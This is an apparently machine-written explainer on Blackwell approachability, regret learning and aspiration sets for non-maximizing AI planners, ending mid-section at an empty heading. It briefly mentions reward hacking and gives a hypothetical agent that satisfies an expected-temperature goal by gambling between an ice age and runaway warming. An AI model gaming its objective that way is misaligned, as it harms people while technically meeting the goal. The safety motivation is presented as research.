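# Blackwell Approachability and Convex Aspiration Sets over Several Metrics

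## Vector payoffs, target sets and aspirations

Blackwell approachability, founded by the statistician David Blackwell in 1956, is a part of game theory about repeated decisions whose results have to meet several criteria at once. A player and an opponent play repeated rounds, each of which yields a list of numbers instead of a single score. The player tries to bring the running average of those lists into a chosen region, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell's theorem identifies the convex regions for which this is possible.

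AI safety researchers have more recently taken up a task that looks much the same. They design planners, which are programs that choose actions using a model of their surroundings. They give each planner a region in which the expected results of its actions should fall, rather than a score to maximize. How far Blackwell's theory applies to this newer work depends on details of both tasks, which take a little geometry and probability to state.

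### Payoffs as points, goals as regions

A vector payoff is the list of numbers a player receives at one step, one for each criterion. In *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, Mannor and Shimkin (2004) give the example of a greenhouse, where a controller must manage both temperature and humidity. With invented figures, an hour of heating might give the payoff (26, 60), meaning 26 °C and 60 percent humidity, and an hour of cooling might give (16, 76). Each of these payoffs is a point in the plane, and with d criteria a payoff is a point in d dimensions.

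The target set is the set of payoff vectors that the player wants the long-run average to reach. Suppose the plants need 18 to 24 °C and 50 to 70 percent humidity. The target set is then a rectangle. (Mannor and Shimkin draw a less regular region, since the humidity that a greenhouse can allow depends on its temperature.) Neither heating nor cooling gives a payoff in the rectangle, but one hour of each averages to (21, 68), which is inside it.

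A mixed action assigns a probability to each available action. A controller that tosses a fair coin every hour to choose between heating and cooling has an expected payoff of (21, 68) each hour, although its actual payoff in any single hour is never that.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, unlike a ring. Convexity matters here because any weighted average of points in a convex set is also in the set. Long-run averages and expectations are both weighted averages, the first over time and the second over chance.

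A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary. In the plane the boundary is a straight line. For example, the points with temperature at most 24 form a half-space. In general, a half-space consists of all points x with y·x ≤ b, where y is a fixed direction, b is a fixed number, and y·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The greenhouse rectangle is the overlap of four half-spaces. Every convex set that includes its boundary is an overlap of half-spaces, though a disc needs infinitely many. A bounded overlap of finitely many half-spaces is a convex polytope.

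Projecting a point onto a set means finding the point of the set nearest to it. Suppose the running average in the greenhouse is (27, 74). The nearest point of the rectangle is the corner (24, 70), which is 3 units away in temperature and 4 in humidity, so the distance is 5. The direction from the average to that corner, (−3, −4), is the steering direction. Blackwell's strategy has the player push in this direction in payoff space next.

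The same corner also gives a half-space containing the target rectangle, 3t + 4h ≤ 352, where t is temperature and h is humidity. The current average gives 377, so the line 3t + 4h = 352 separates it from the target. Projecting an outside point onto a closed convex set always yields a single nearest point and such a separating half-space. This can fail for a ring, which is not convex. From its centre, every point of the inner rim is equally near, so there is no single right direction to push the average.

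### States, policies and expected totals

The greenhouse controller described so far faces the same choice every hour. But in many tasks, an action also changes what the agent can do next. The usual model for such tasks is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, gives a small example. An agent starts at home and wants apples. It can stay at home all day, walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it at home with no apples. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and the day ends.

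A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, "walk, then buy two packs" involves no randomness, while "walk, then toss a coin between one pack and two" does. Some policies depend only on the current state, while others also depend on a memory of earlier steps.

An evaluation metric is a measured quantity that is relevant to the task. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, work with d such metrics at once. They write f(s, a, s′) for the vector of changes in the metrics when action a leads from state s to state s′. Adding up these changes over one episode, from the first state to a final one, gives the total:

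τ = f(s₀, a₁, s₁) + f(s₁, a₂, s₂) + … + f(s_{T−1}, a_T, s_T).

For a policy π and starting state s₀, the expected total V^π(s₀) is the average of τ over all random outcomes, including those of the policy's own random choices.

To illustrate the sum with the market example, we add money spent as a second metric to SatisfIA's count of apples. A pack costs EUR 3 and the fare is EUR 1.50. Walking and buying two packs always gives a total of (6, 6). Taking transport and buying two packs if the market is still open gives (6, 7.50) with probability 2/3 and (0, 1.50) with probability 1/3. The expected total is then (4, 5.50), although no day ends with four apples.

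### Why state a goal as a set

In most work on planning and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total of a single number. Dima and colleagues object that many tasks are hard to reduce to such a number. They also worry that if the number is slightly wrong, an agent may find an unintended way to score highly, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodhart's law is the related observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone optimizes it.

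Their alternative is an aspiration set, a convex set in which the expected total has to lie. A shopping errand serves as their example: buy 10 pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any combination, for at most EUR 1 per item. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the aspiration set is

{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

The triple (4, 6, 8.50) is in the set, and so is (10, 0, 10). The triple (4, 5, 8) is outside because one piece of fruit is missing. More surprisingly to anyone used to maximizing, (6, 6, 9) is outside as well, although it means more fruit for less money. The errand was for ten. As for the price, the formula limits the bill and leaves single items alone, so an orange at EUR 1.50 is acceptable if the others are cheap enough. (It also puts no floor under c. Dima and colleagues want aspiration sets to be bounded, so the sensible reading adds c ≥ 0, which shop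 prices guarantee anyway.)

Every condition in the formula is linear, including "at most EUR 1 per item", which becomes c − o − a ≤ 0 when multiplied out. Each condition therefore defines a half-space, and the target set is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. No convex set can exactly express the errand "ten pieces, all of one kind", because it allows (10, 0, 8) and (0, 10, 8) but not their midpoint (5, 5, 8).

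The example shows two reasons the approach is appealing. First, the target set defines the trade-offs. An orange can replace an apple one for one, and the planner never needs an exchange rate between fruit and euros, because Dima and colleagues never combine the metrics into one value. Second, a metric only has to describe an aspect of the task, so it need not be something to increase. Several metrics together may describe a single objective, such as making a cup of tea.

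Engineers have long specified systems this way. Mannor and Shimkin give the examples of temperature regulators, which must stay within perhaps a degree of a nominal value, and communication networks that guarantee a user a minimum bandwidth and a maximum share of lost data. The network guarantee is a rectangle with no upper limit on bandwidth, since extra bandwidth does no harm. They add that a provider could allow a higher loss ratio once the data rate passes a certain level, which ties the two criteria together. Read literally, that rule puts a step in the boundary and makes the set non-convex, whereas an allowance that rises linearly with the rate would keep it convex. Convexity therefore restricts what a designer can ask for, though a modest change to the specification is often enough to make the set convex.

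Writing a goal as a set still requires judgment about where to put the boundary. If the limit is EUR 10.00, a bill of EUR 10.01 fails. A condition on expected totals can also still allow unreasonable individual outcomes. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent whose task is to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial value in expectation. The agent could meet this condition by randomizing, with the right odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

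### Simon's aspiration levels

The word "aspiration" comes from psychology, where an aspiration level is the lowest value on a scale that a person finds acceptable. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the term to German work by Dembo in 1931 and to Lewin's English version of 1935. The economist Herbert Simon brought it into the theory of choice in 1955, a year before Blackwell's theorem.

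In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon considers a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon raises the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both were very satisfactory. One of his replies is that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. He also suggests that a yes-or-no valuation may be a fair approximation when the value of additional money falls steeply.

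Simon then turns to vector payoffs. He complains that classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", because it needs a single scale on which to rank everything. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no such scale. Simon proposes setting a level kᵢ for each component and calling a payoff V satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. With two components, he draws the satisfactory payoffs as the quadrant above one line and to the right of another, which is a convex target set, though he does not call it that.

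Simon also saw that in linear programming (optimization under linear constraints), a requirement that the payoff exceed some amount is just one more inequality. The problem becomes one of feasibility, so any plan that satisfies the inequalities will do, even if a better one exists.

Simon's 1956 sequel used the word "satisfice" for such behaviour. In a passage that Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017) reproduces, Simon describes an organism looking for a path that permits "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs". Simon (1996) still used the same rule in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where an alternative satisfices if it meets the aspirations along all dimensions, without any common utility function.

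Mannor and Shimkin linked aspirations to approachability in 2004. They define the controller's goal as a target set, then remark in passing that Simon's decision makers accept "good enough" alternatives that meet aspiration levels fixed beforehand, citing the 1996 book. This connection predates the current work on aspiration-based planners by two decades.

The resemblance has limits. Simon's aspiration levels rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are not, whereas the user of an aspiration planner supplies the set. Simon's quadrant also has no upper bound. He wrote in 1996 that people settle for enough "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice", since they cannot find the best option. Dima and colleagues, however, want to be able to exclude the twelfth piece of fruit even when the planner could easily get it. For a single metric,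 they recover something close to Simon's case by letting the aspiration set run from some value e up to the highest expected total that any policy can reach. SatisfIA's reason for going further is that an agent told to achieve "at least e" could still maximize.

### The two tasks

The older task is about a long-run average and an arbitrary opponent. In each round the player and the opponent choose their actions simultaneously, and the player receives a vector payoff that depends on both. If m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on are these payoffs, the average after n rounds is

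m̂ₙ = (m₀ + m₁ + … + mₙ₋₁) / n.

Given a target set, the player needs a policy that makes the distance from m̂ₙ to the set go to zero as n grows, whatever policy the opponent uses. The player's policy may use the whole history of play, including the current average.

Mannor and Shimkin place no restriction on the opponent except that it cannot see the future. They do not define a payoff for it, because its motives do not affect the requirement. The opponent can represent other agents or a natural environment that changes in ways the player cannot predict. In Blackwell's original task, every round is the same game. Mannor and Shimkin use a more general form in which the actions also change the game's state.

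The newer task is about one episode in a known environment. The planner has an MDP with all its transition probabilities, a starting state s₀ and an aspiration set 𝓔₀ in the form of a convex polytope. Dima and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can never return to a state after leaving it, so every episode comes to an end. The planner needs a policy π with

V^π(s₀) ∈ 𝓔₀,

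which is to say that the expected total of the episode lies in the aspiration set. Their planning algorithm constructs such a policy step by step, provided that at least one expected total within the agent's reach lies in the set.

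## Blackwell's theorem: which convex sets can be approached

Blackwell's starting point was John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which concerns games with a single score. Let g(x, y) be a loss that the player wants to keep low, where x is the player's mixed action and y is the opponent's. If the player commits first, the opponent can pick the worst y for that x, so the lowest loss the player can guarantee is min_x max_y g(x, y). If the opponent commits first, the player can reply to y, and the loss becomes max_y min_x g(x, y). The two values are equal by the theorem, so the player gains no advantage from moving second, and some fixed x keeps the loss at or below this value for every y.

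Vectors have no natural order from low to high, so Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, instead considered which sets a player can bring the payoff into. The paper settles this question for convex sets. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, describe the result as a partial rescue of the minimax theorem, which fails for vector payoffs in a single round but has a version that holds for the average over many rounds.

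### The repeated game

The player chooses a mixed action x from a set X, the opponent chooses y from a set Y, and m(x, y) is the expected payoff vector. Both sets are convex, closed and bounded. The function m is affine in each argument, so if the player mixes two actions half and half, the payoff against any fixed y is halfway between the payoffs of the two actions, and the same holds for the opponent. Expected payoffs are always affine in this way when both sides randomize over finite lists of actions.

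Suppose for now that the player receives exactly the expected payoff each round, rather than a random draw. Let m_t be the payoff in round t, m̂_T the average of the first T payoffs, and d_T the distance from m̂_T to the target set S. Then S is approachable if some strategy brings d_T to zero uniformly, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a round, the same for all opponents, after which d_T stays below ε. An opponent therefore cannot delay convergence indefinitely.

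The definition in Farina's *Blackwell Approachability* (2023) also lets the opponent see the player's x before choosing y in each round, and the theorem still holds. However, the theorem requires the same function m in every round.

### Three conditions

Abernethy and colleagues separate three things that a player might be able to do with a convex target set S.

- S is satisfiable if a single x gives m(x, y) ∈ S for every y.
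- S meets the half-space condition if, for every half-space H that contains S, some x gives m(x, y) ∈ H for every y. Different half-spaces may need different actions.
- S meets the response condition if, for every y, some reply x gives m(x, y) ∈ S.

If a set is satisfiable, the player can play the same x forever and has nothing to learn. The response condition looks much weaker because it lets the player see y before choosing x. With a single score and a target of the form "at most c", the two conditions are equivalent by the minimax theorem.

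When the payoff has two entries, a target can meet the response condition without being satisfiable. In an example from Abernethy and colleagues, x and y are numbers between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair (x, y), and the target is the diagonal, the set of points (z, z) with z between 0 and 1. If x is read as a forecast and y as the outcome, the player wants the average forecast to match the average outcome. The response condition holds because the player can reply to any y with x = y. But the diagonal is not satisfiable, because no single x equals every y.

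The half-space condition also holds, and the player needs only the two extreme actions, x = 0 and x = 1, to meet it. A half-space a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ ≤ b contains the diagonal exactly when it contains the endpoints (0, 0) and (1, 1), which means b is at least 0 and at least a₁ + a₂. If a₂ is positive, the opponent's most damaging choice is y = 1, and playing x = 1 gives a₁ + a₂, which is at most b. If a₂ is zero or negative, the most damaging choice is y = 0, and playing x = 0 gives 0, which is also at most b.

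*Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (Telgarsky, 2011) helps explain why the minimax theorem does not make the diagonal satisfiable. A point lies in a closed convex set only if it lies in every half-space that contains the set, and each half-space corresponds to a direction. A player who commits to a single x therefore faces both the opponent's choice of y and the choice of the direction in which the payoff looks worst. Telgarsky treats the direction as the move of a third player, who in effect cooperates with the opponent. The minimax theorem covers any one fixed direction, but not the case where the opponent and the third player act together. In the diagonal game, x = 0 protects against averages with too much x and x = 1 against averages with too little, but no action does both. Over many rounds, the player can correct whichever error has built up.

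### The theorem

Blackwell's theorem establishes that three statements about a closed convex set S are equivalent: S is approachable, S meets the half-space condition, and S meets the response condition. Abernethy and colleagues note that people usually attribute the half-space version to Blackwell, and that the response version is essentially one of his corollaries. The response condition is often easier to think about, while the half-space condition supplies the actions that the player's strategy uses.

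To get from responses to half-spaces, take any half-space H = {z : a·z ≤ b} that contains S. The number a·m(x, y) is a single score, which the player wants to keep at or below b. By the response condition, every y has a reply that puts the payoff in S and hence in H, so

max_y min_x a·m(x, y) ≤ b.

Sion's minimax theorem, a generalization of von Neumann's, allows the order of the two operations to be swapped here, because X and Y are convex, closed and bounded and the score is affine in each argument. Hence

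min_x max_y a·m(x, y) ≤ b.

The x that attains this minimum keeps the payoff in H against every y, as the half-space condition requires.

For the other direction, suppose that the response condition fails. Then for some y₀, the payoff m(x, y₀) lies outside S for every x in X. Let U be the set of these payoffs. U is convex, closed, bounded and disjoint from S, so the separating hyperplane theorem gives a hyperplane with S on one side and U strictly on the other. The half-space on S's side contains S, but no action puts the payoff in it when the opponent plays y₀. So the half-space condition fails too.

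The proof does not give the player a strategy. The replies in the response condition cannot serve as one, because they depend on y, which the player does not know in advance. In the diagonal game, for example, the player cannot follow the instruction "play x = y". The replies only imply, by Sion's theorem, that suitable actions exist for the half-spaces.

Approachability implies the half-space condition for a simpler reason. A strategy that approaches S also approaches every larger set, including every half-space that contains S. By reducing the question to a single score, MIT's *Approachability in Two-Player Games* proves that if the player can approach a half-space, one fixed action keeps the payoff inside it. It remains to show that the half-space condition is enough for approachability, which Blackwell's strategy does.

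### When the conditions fail

Suppose again that the opponent has an action y₀ without a good reply, and repeats it every round regardless of past play. Every payoff then lies in U, and so does the average, because U is convex. Some positive distance δ separates U from S, so the average can never get closer to S than δ. In Blackwell's terms, the opponent can exclude S, which means that the opponent can keep the average at least some fixed distance from S after a certain round.

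A closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable, which *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) lists among Blackwell's corollaries. The two cases also differ in total error, which is roughly the distance to the set multiplied by the number of rounds, T. According to *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024), the worst-case total error grows at least in proportion to T for every algorithm if the set is not approachable, while the best algorithm keeps it to the order of √T if the set is approachable.

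Approachability fails in the diagonal game if the player is restricted to x ≤ 0.8. An opponent who always plays y = 1 then keeps the average at least 0.2/√2, or about 0.141, away from the diagonal. Blackwell's condition fails for the half-space where the first entry is at least as large as the second.

In *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, Perchet (2018) reports that checking whether a target is approachable is NP-hard even when the target is a single point, so no known method does it efficiently for all large games. The player doesn't need this check, because Perchet shows that a natural extension of Blackwell's strategy brings the average as close to the target as any strategy can guarantee. Let δ be the distance that remains when the opponent commits to its worst y and the player gives the best reply. The expected distance then exceeds δ by at most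 an amount of order 1/√T, and the player never has to compute δ. In the restricted game, the player responds to a shortage of x by playing x = 0.8, the largest value allowed, and if the opponent always plays 1, the average ends up near (0.8, 1).

### Blackwell's strategy

Suppose now that the half-space condition holds. Before each round T after the first, the player does the following.

1. Compute the average m̂_{T−1} of the payoffs so far.
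2. Find the point p of S nearest to it. If the average is already in S, play anything.
3. Otherwise take the half-space H that contains S and whose boundary passes through p at right angles to the line from the average to p. In symbols, H consists of all z with (m̂_{T−1} − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0.
4. Play an action x that keeps m(x, y) in H for every y.

The half-space condition ensures that the last step is possible. When both sides have finitely many actions, the player can find such an x by solving a game with a single score, which is a linear program. Perchet points out that the strategy depends only on the payoffs received, so the player does not have to observe the opponent's actions.

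New payoffs need not land in S. In the greenhouse, suppose nine hours of unusual weather give an average of (27, 74), which is 5 units from the rectangle. The half-space is again 3t + 4h ≤ 352. An hour at (26, 60) is too hot for the plants, but it satisfies the inequality. It moves the average to (26.9, 72.6) and reduces the distance to about 3.9. Even an hour at (16, 76), which lies on the boundary of the half-space, reduces the distance to about 4.6.

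The proof that this always works fits in a few lines. Let p be the point nearest to the previous average. Multiplying the new average by T recovers the sum of the payoffs, so

T(m̂_T − p) = (T−1)(m̂_{T−1} − p) + (m_T − p).

Now take squared lengths on both sides. Since p is a point of S, the distance d_T is at most the length of m̂_T − p, and therefore

T²d_T² ≤ (T−1)²d_{T−1}² + |m_T − p|² + 2(T−1)(m̂_{T−1} − p)·(m_T − p).

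The last term is where the player's choice matters. It is zero if the average was already in S, because then m̂_{T−1} = p. Otherwise it is zero or negative, because the player chose an action that puts m_T in the half-space H. Let R be a bound on the distance between a payoff and a point of S that the strategy may project onto. Dropping the last term leaves

T²d_T² ≤ (T−1)²d_{T−1}² + R².

Each round therefore adds at most R² to the quantity T²d_T². After T rounds it is at most TR², and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives

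d_T ≤ R/√T.

The half-space condition keeps the last term from being positive, so each round adds at most a fixed amount, and dividing by T² shrinks the total. Without the condition, the last term could be positive and, because of its factor of T − 1, could grow from round to round. The opponent could then keep pushing the average away from the set.

The constant R depends on the units. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, scales payoffs and target to lie within distance 1 of the origin, so R is at most 2 and the bound is 2/√T. If everything lies in a square with sides of length 1, as in the diagonal game, then R = √2. The bound then guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 after 200 rounds and at most 0.01 after 20,000. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many rounds.

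The player can make small errors and still get close to the target. Perchet considers a player whose action misses the half-space slightly, so that the product (m̂_{T−1} − p)·(m_T − p) can be as high as some ε instead of zero. If ε is the same in every round, the bound on the expected squared distance converges to ε. If the errors shrink to zero, the average still converges to the target.

The theorem does not restrict the path the average takes to the target. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) adds a second set in which the average must lie after every history that can occur. If the player can meet this constraint, the average converges to the target as fast as it would without it.

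The nearest point is also only one way to choose a steering direction, and no-regret learning supplies others.

### What random play adds

When the player draws its action at random, the half-space in the fourth step contains the expected payoff, but the actual payoff may fall outside it. The proof still works if we take expectations. Conditional on past play, the expected value of the last term is still zero or negative, so the recursion holds for the expected value of d_T². The expected squared distance is therefore at most R²/T, and the expected distance is at most R/√T.

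A bound on the expected squared distance also limits the chance that the distance is large. With R = √2 and 20,000 rounds, the chance that it is 0.05 or more is at most 4 percent. Perchet gives a stronger guarantee, that the chance of the distance ever reaching a level η after round n is at most a constant divided by η²n. For convex targets, Perchet sharpens this to a bound that falls exponentially in n. The average therefore converges to the target with probability 1.

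Telgarsky proves that a target is approachable with random payoffs exactly when it is approachable with their expected values. The random draws can still affect the speed of approach. Suppose that player and opponent each show heads or tails, and that the payoff is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. The target is 0. A player who tosses a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, so the player meets the target in expectation from the first round. But if the opponent also tosses a fair coin, each actual payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the player does. After T rounds, the average payoff has a standard deviation of 1/√T, which is 0.01 for T = 10,000. The 1/√T rate is therefore the best possible in such games, up to a constant.

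Perchet shows that a player can also choose actions using expected payoffs instead of realized ones, because the difference between their averages shrinks to zero.

### The diagonal game, round by round

In the diagonal game, if the average of x exceeds that of y, the half-space is the set of points whose first entry is at most the second. Only x = 0 keeps the payoff there for every y, since y may be 0. If the average of x is lower than that of y, the same argument gives x = 1. When the averages are equal, any action works, so let the player choose x = 0 then and in the first round. Against an opponent who plays 1, 0, 1, 1, the game runs as follows.

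| Round | x | y | Average payoff | Distance to the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.236 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.177 |

The distance increases in the third round, so the strategy does not bring the average closer in every round. After the average reaches the target, a new payoff may move it outside again, though by less and less in later rounds.

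After four rounds the general bound is √2/√4, or 0.707, while the actual distance is a quarter of that. The gap keeps widening. Let D be the sum of all x so far minus the sum of all y. The distance to the diagonal is |D|/(T√2). When D is positive the player chooses x = 0, so D either stays the same or falls by at most 1. When D is negative the player chooses x = 1, so D stays the same or rises by at most 1. From zero it can move by at most 1 in either direction. D therefore never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, and

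d_T ≤ 1/(T√2).

This guarantees a distance of 0.01 after 71 rounds instead of 20,000.

The general proof does not show this because it adds the full R² for every round. If the target is a single point in the plane, a payoff at right angles to the line from the target to the average increases T²d_T² by its full squared length, and over many such rounds T·d_T grows like √T. When the target is the diagonal, such a payoff is parallel to the target and adds nothing to T²d_T². The only error is D, a single number, which the player always pushes back towards zero. The result also holds if actions are drawn at random, because the player only uses x = 0 and x = 1, which involve no randomness.

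Perchet remarks that a forecaster who only has to get the average right can predict whatever happened last time. In the diagonal game, this even simpler rule means copying the opponent's previous y. Everything in the sum D then cancels except the first x and the last y, so D again stays between −1 and 1.

Perchet and Mannor (2013), in *Approachability, fast and slow*, characterize the possible rates of approach and show that a player can sometimes approach a set at rate 1/T. Their conditions involve both the geometry of the target set and properties of the game, and do not further restrict the opponent's behaviour.

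### Targets that are not convex

The derivation of the rate required a nearest point p and an action that keeps the payoff on the opposite side of the boundary through p from the average, but it did not use convexity directly. A closed set is called a B-set, after Blackwell, if such a point and action exist for every point outside the set. If several points are equally near, only one of them has to work. Blackwell proved that every B-set is approachable. Hou, and later Spinat, proved the converse, so a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set.

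The response condition does not guarantee approachability when the target is not convex. Suppose the player can wait, for a payoff of (0, 0), or go, for a payoff of (1, y), where the opponent chooses y between 0 and 1. The target consists of the points (1/2, z) with z between 0 and 1/4, and the points (1, z) with z between 1/4 and 1. A player who knew y could always get an expected payoff in the target by tossing a fair coin between waiting and going when y is at most 1/2, and going for certain when y is higher.

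Yet the player cannot approach this target. Late in the game, each round moves the average only slightly, so it cannot jump between the pieces and would have to settle near one of them. While the average is near the piece at 1, the player has to go almost every time, and the opponent can play y = 0 until the second entry drops well below 1/4. While it is near the piece at 1/2, the opponent can play y = 1, which pulls the second entry up towards 1/2.

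The opponent cannot exclude the target either. If the player knows that the game will last 2n rounds, it can go for the first n and then check the average of y. If the average is at least 1/2, the player reaches the piece at 1 by going for the remaining rounds. If it is lower, the player reaches the piece at 1/2 by waiting instead. By repeating this over longer and longer stretches, the player can keep returning to the target, though it cannot stay there.

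Telgarsky credits Blackwell's 1956 paper with the first game in which a set is neither approachable nor excludable. Blackwell also conjectured that a dichotomy would hold under a weaker definition, in which the player knows the number of rounds in advance and only the final average counts. Vieille proved this in *Weak Approachability* (1992), using games in continuous time. Telgarsky instead shows that if the minimax theorem applies in every direction, each set is either approachable or avoidable. A set such as the two-piece target is avoidable, meaning that the opponent can force the average out of some fixed neighbourhood of the set infinitely often.

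Even when a non-convex target is approachable, steering the average towards the nearest point of the target may fail. The target might consist of a B-set and another region where the average cannot stay, and the nearest point may belong to that region. Telgarsky proposes running the strategy on the B-set alone, but adds that it is unclear how a player could find a strategy directly from the larger set.

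## Approaching a set through no-regret learning

No-regret learning studies repeated choices whose average loss comes to match that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It offers alternatives to Blackwell's choice of direction for steering the average payoff toward a set. Blackwell pointed out in 1954 that approachability leads to no-regret strategies, before James Hannan's paper on no-regret play appeared in 1957. Abernethy and colleagues later proved a converse, that any no-regret algorithm yields a strategy for approaching convex sets.

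### Regret

Their version of no-regret learning is online linear optimization. In each round t, a learner chooses a point w_t from a bounded convex set W. Only then does it see a cost vector f_t, and it pays f_t·w_t. An adversary may pick the cost vectors. After T rounds, the regret is the learner's total cost minus that of the best single point in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ f_t·w_t − min_{w∈W} Σ f_t·w.

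Suppose a commuter has two routes, and W contains all ways of dividing the probability between them. Over three days, route A takes 30, 50 and 20 minutes and route B takes 40, 30 and 40. If the commuter chooses by tossing a fair coin each morning, the expected total is 105 minutes. Always taking A would have resulted in a total of 100, so the regret is 5 minutes.

A no-regret algorithm keeps regret on the order of √T against every sequence of costs, so the regret per round goes to zero. The standard example is online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2003. After each round, the learner moves from w_t to w_t − ηf_t, where η is a small step size, and projects the result onto W. With a suitable step size, the regret is at most DG√T, where D is the diameter of W and G is the length of the longest cost vector.

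### Regrets as a vector payoff

The way approachability produces no-regret algorithms is easiest to see when the player has a finite list of actions. After each round, the player records how much more it would have earned by using each action. These numbers form a vector payoff with one entry per action, and the target is the set of all vectors without a positive entry. A player who knew the opponent's mixed action could play the best reply and regret nothing, so the response condition holds and Blackwell's theorem applies.

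Hart and Mas-Colell worked out Blackwell's strategy for this game, as *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) recounts. The player ignores actions with negative average regret and chooses among the others with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If the average regrets are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

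A short calculation shows why. The nearest target point has zeros in place of the positive entries, so the average lies in the direction (0.3, 0.1, 0) from it. If the three actions would earn u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the next round, the player expects to earn ¾u₁ + ¼u₂. The product of (0.3, 0.1, 0) with the expected regrets is then

0.3u₁ + 0.1u₂ − 0.4(¾u₁ + ¼u₂) = 0,

whatever the opponent does. The expected payoff always lies on the boundary of Blackwell's half-space.

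### Distance as a maximum of linear functions

Deriving approachability from no-regret learning requires a different way to measure distance. A convex cone is a set that contains all sums and nonnegative multiples of its points. For example, the vectors with no positive entries form a convex cone. The polar cone C° of a cone C consists of all vectors w with w·z ≤ 0 for every z in C, so each nonzero w in C° defines a half-space {z : w·z ≤ 0} that contains C. The polar cone of the vectors with no positive entries is the set of vectors with no negative entries.

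The distance from a point r to a closed convex cone C is

dist(r, C) = max w·r, over all w in C° of length at most 1.

The point (3, 4) is 5 units from the same cone in the plane. Its inner product with the direction (1, 0) is 3, while with (0.6, 0.8) it is 5, which equals the distance.

To prove the identity, let p be the point of C nearest to r. Then r − p is perpendicular to p and belongs to C°. For any w in C° of length at most 1, w·p is at most zero, so w·r is at most w·(r − p), which is at most the length of r − p. The unit vector along r − p attains this value.

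### From a regret bound to a distance bound

The identity turns the distance from the average payoff to the target S into the kind of benchmark used to define regret. When S is a closed convex cone that meets the half-space condition, Abernethy and colleagues have the player repeat three steps.

1. Obtain w_t from a no-regret algorithm whose choices are the vectors in S° of length at most 1.
2. Play an action x_t with w_t·m(x_t, y) ≤ 0 for every y.
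3. Observe the payoff m_t and give the algorithm the cost vector −m_t.

The no-regret algorithm looks for the direction in which the payoffs have strayed furthest from the target, and the player pushes the opposite way, so −w_t is the steering direction. By the distance identity and the definition of regret,

T·d_T = max_w Σ w·m_t = Σ w_t·m_t + Regret_T ≤ Regret_T,

since the second step makes every term w_t·m_t zero or negative. Dividing by T gives d_T ≤ Regret_T/T. If the regret grows like √T, the distance shrinks like 1/√T.

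In the diagonal game, for example, payoffs stay in the unit square, where the distance to the diagonal equals the distance to the whole line of points (z, z), which is a cone. Its polar cone consists of the multiples of (1, −1), so the algorithm only has to choose a number s_t between −1 and 1, with w_t = s_t(1, −1)/√2. The player chooses x = 0 when s_t is positive and x = 1 when it is negative. Starting from s = 0 with a step size of 1, gradient descent sets s_t to D/√2, where D is again the sum of all x so far minus the sum of all y. Since s_t has the same sign as D, the player makes the same choices as under Blackwell's strategy.

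Against the opponent who plays 1, 0, 1, 1, the regret after four rounds is 1.21, or 0.30 per round, while the distance is 0.177. They differ because the round 2 payoff, (1, 0), was well inside the half-space instead of on its boundary, and the regret bound does not account for such payoffs.

### Lifting a convex set to a cone

Few targets are cones, so Abernethy and colleagues convert the others into cones by adding a coordinate that always equals 1. A payoff r becomes (1, r), and the target S becomes the cone C of all nonnegative multiples of the points (1, s) with s in S. The original target is the slice of C where the first coordinate is 1.

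Distances in the larger space are shorter, but not by much. If ‖S‖ is the greatest distance from the origin to a point of S, then

dist((1, r), C) ≤ dist(r, S) ≤ (1 + ‖S‖)·dist((1, r), C).

For instance, let S be the interval from 1 to 2 and let r = 3, which is 1 away. In the plane, the point (1, 3) is 1/√5, or about 0.447, from the lifted cone. The true distance is 2.24 times as large, and the inequality allows for a factor of 3. The player's guarantee for a general bounded convex set is therefore

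d_T ≤ (1 + ‖S‖)·Regret_T/T.

The factor depends on the choice of origin, which doesn't affect how difficult the task is. The far corner of the greenhouse rectangle, (24, 70), is 74 units from the origin, so the factor is 75. If the engineer measures temperature and humidity from the centre of the rectangle, the factor falls to about 11.4. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (Shimkin, 2018) describes a variant in which the extra coordinate equals ‖S‖ instead of 1 and the factor is only 2. But this coordinate also lengthens every payoff vector, which raises the regret bound.

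### From approachability back to regret

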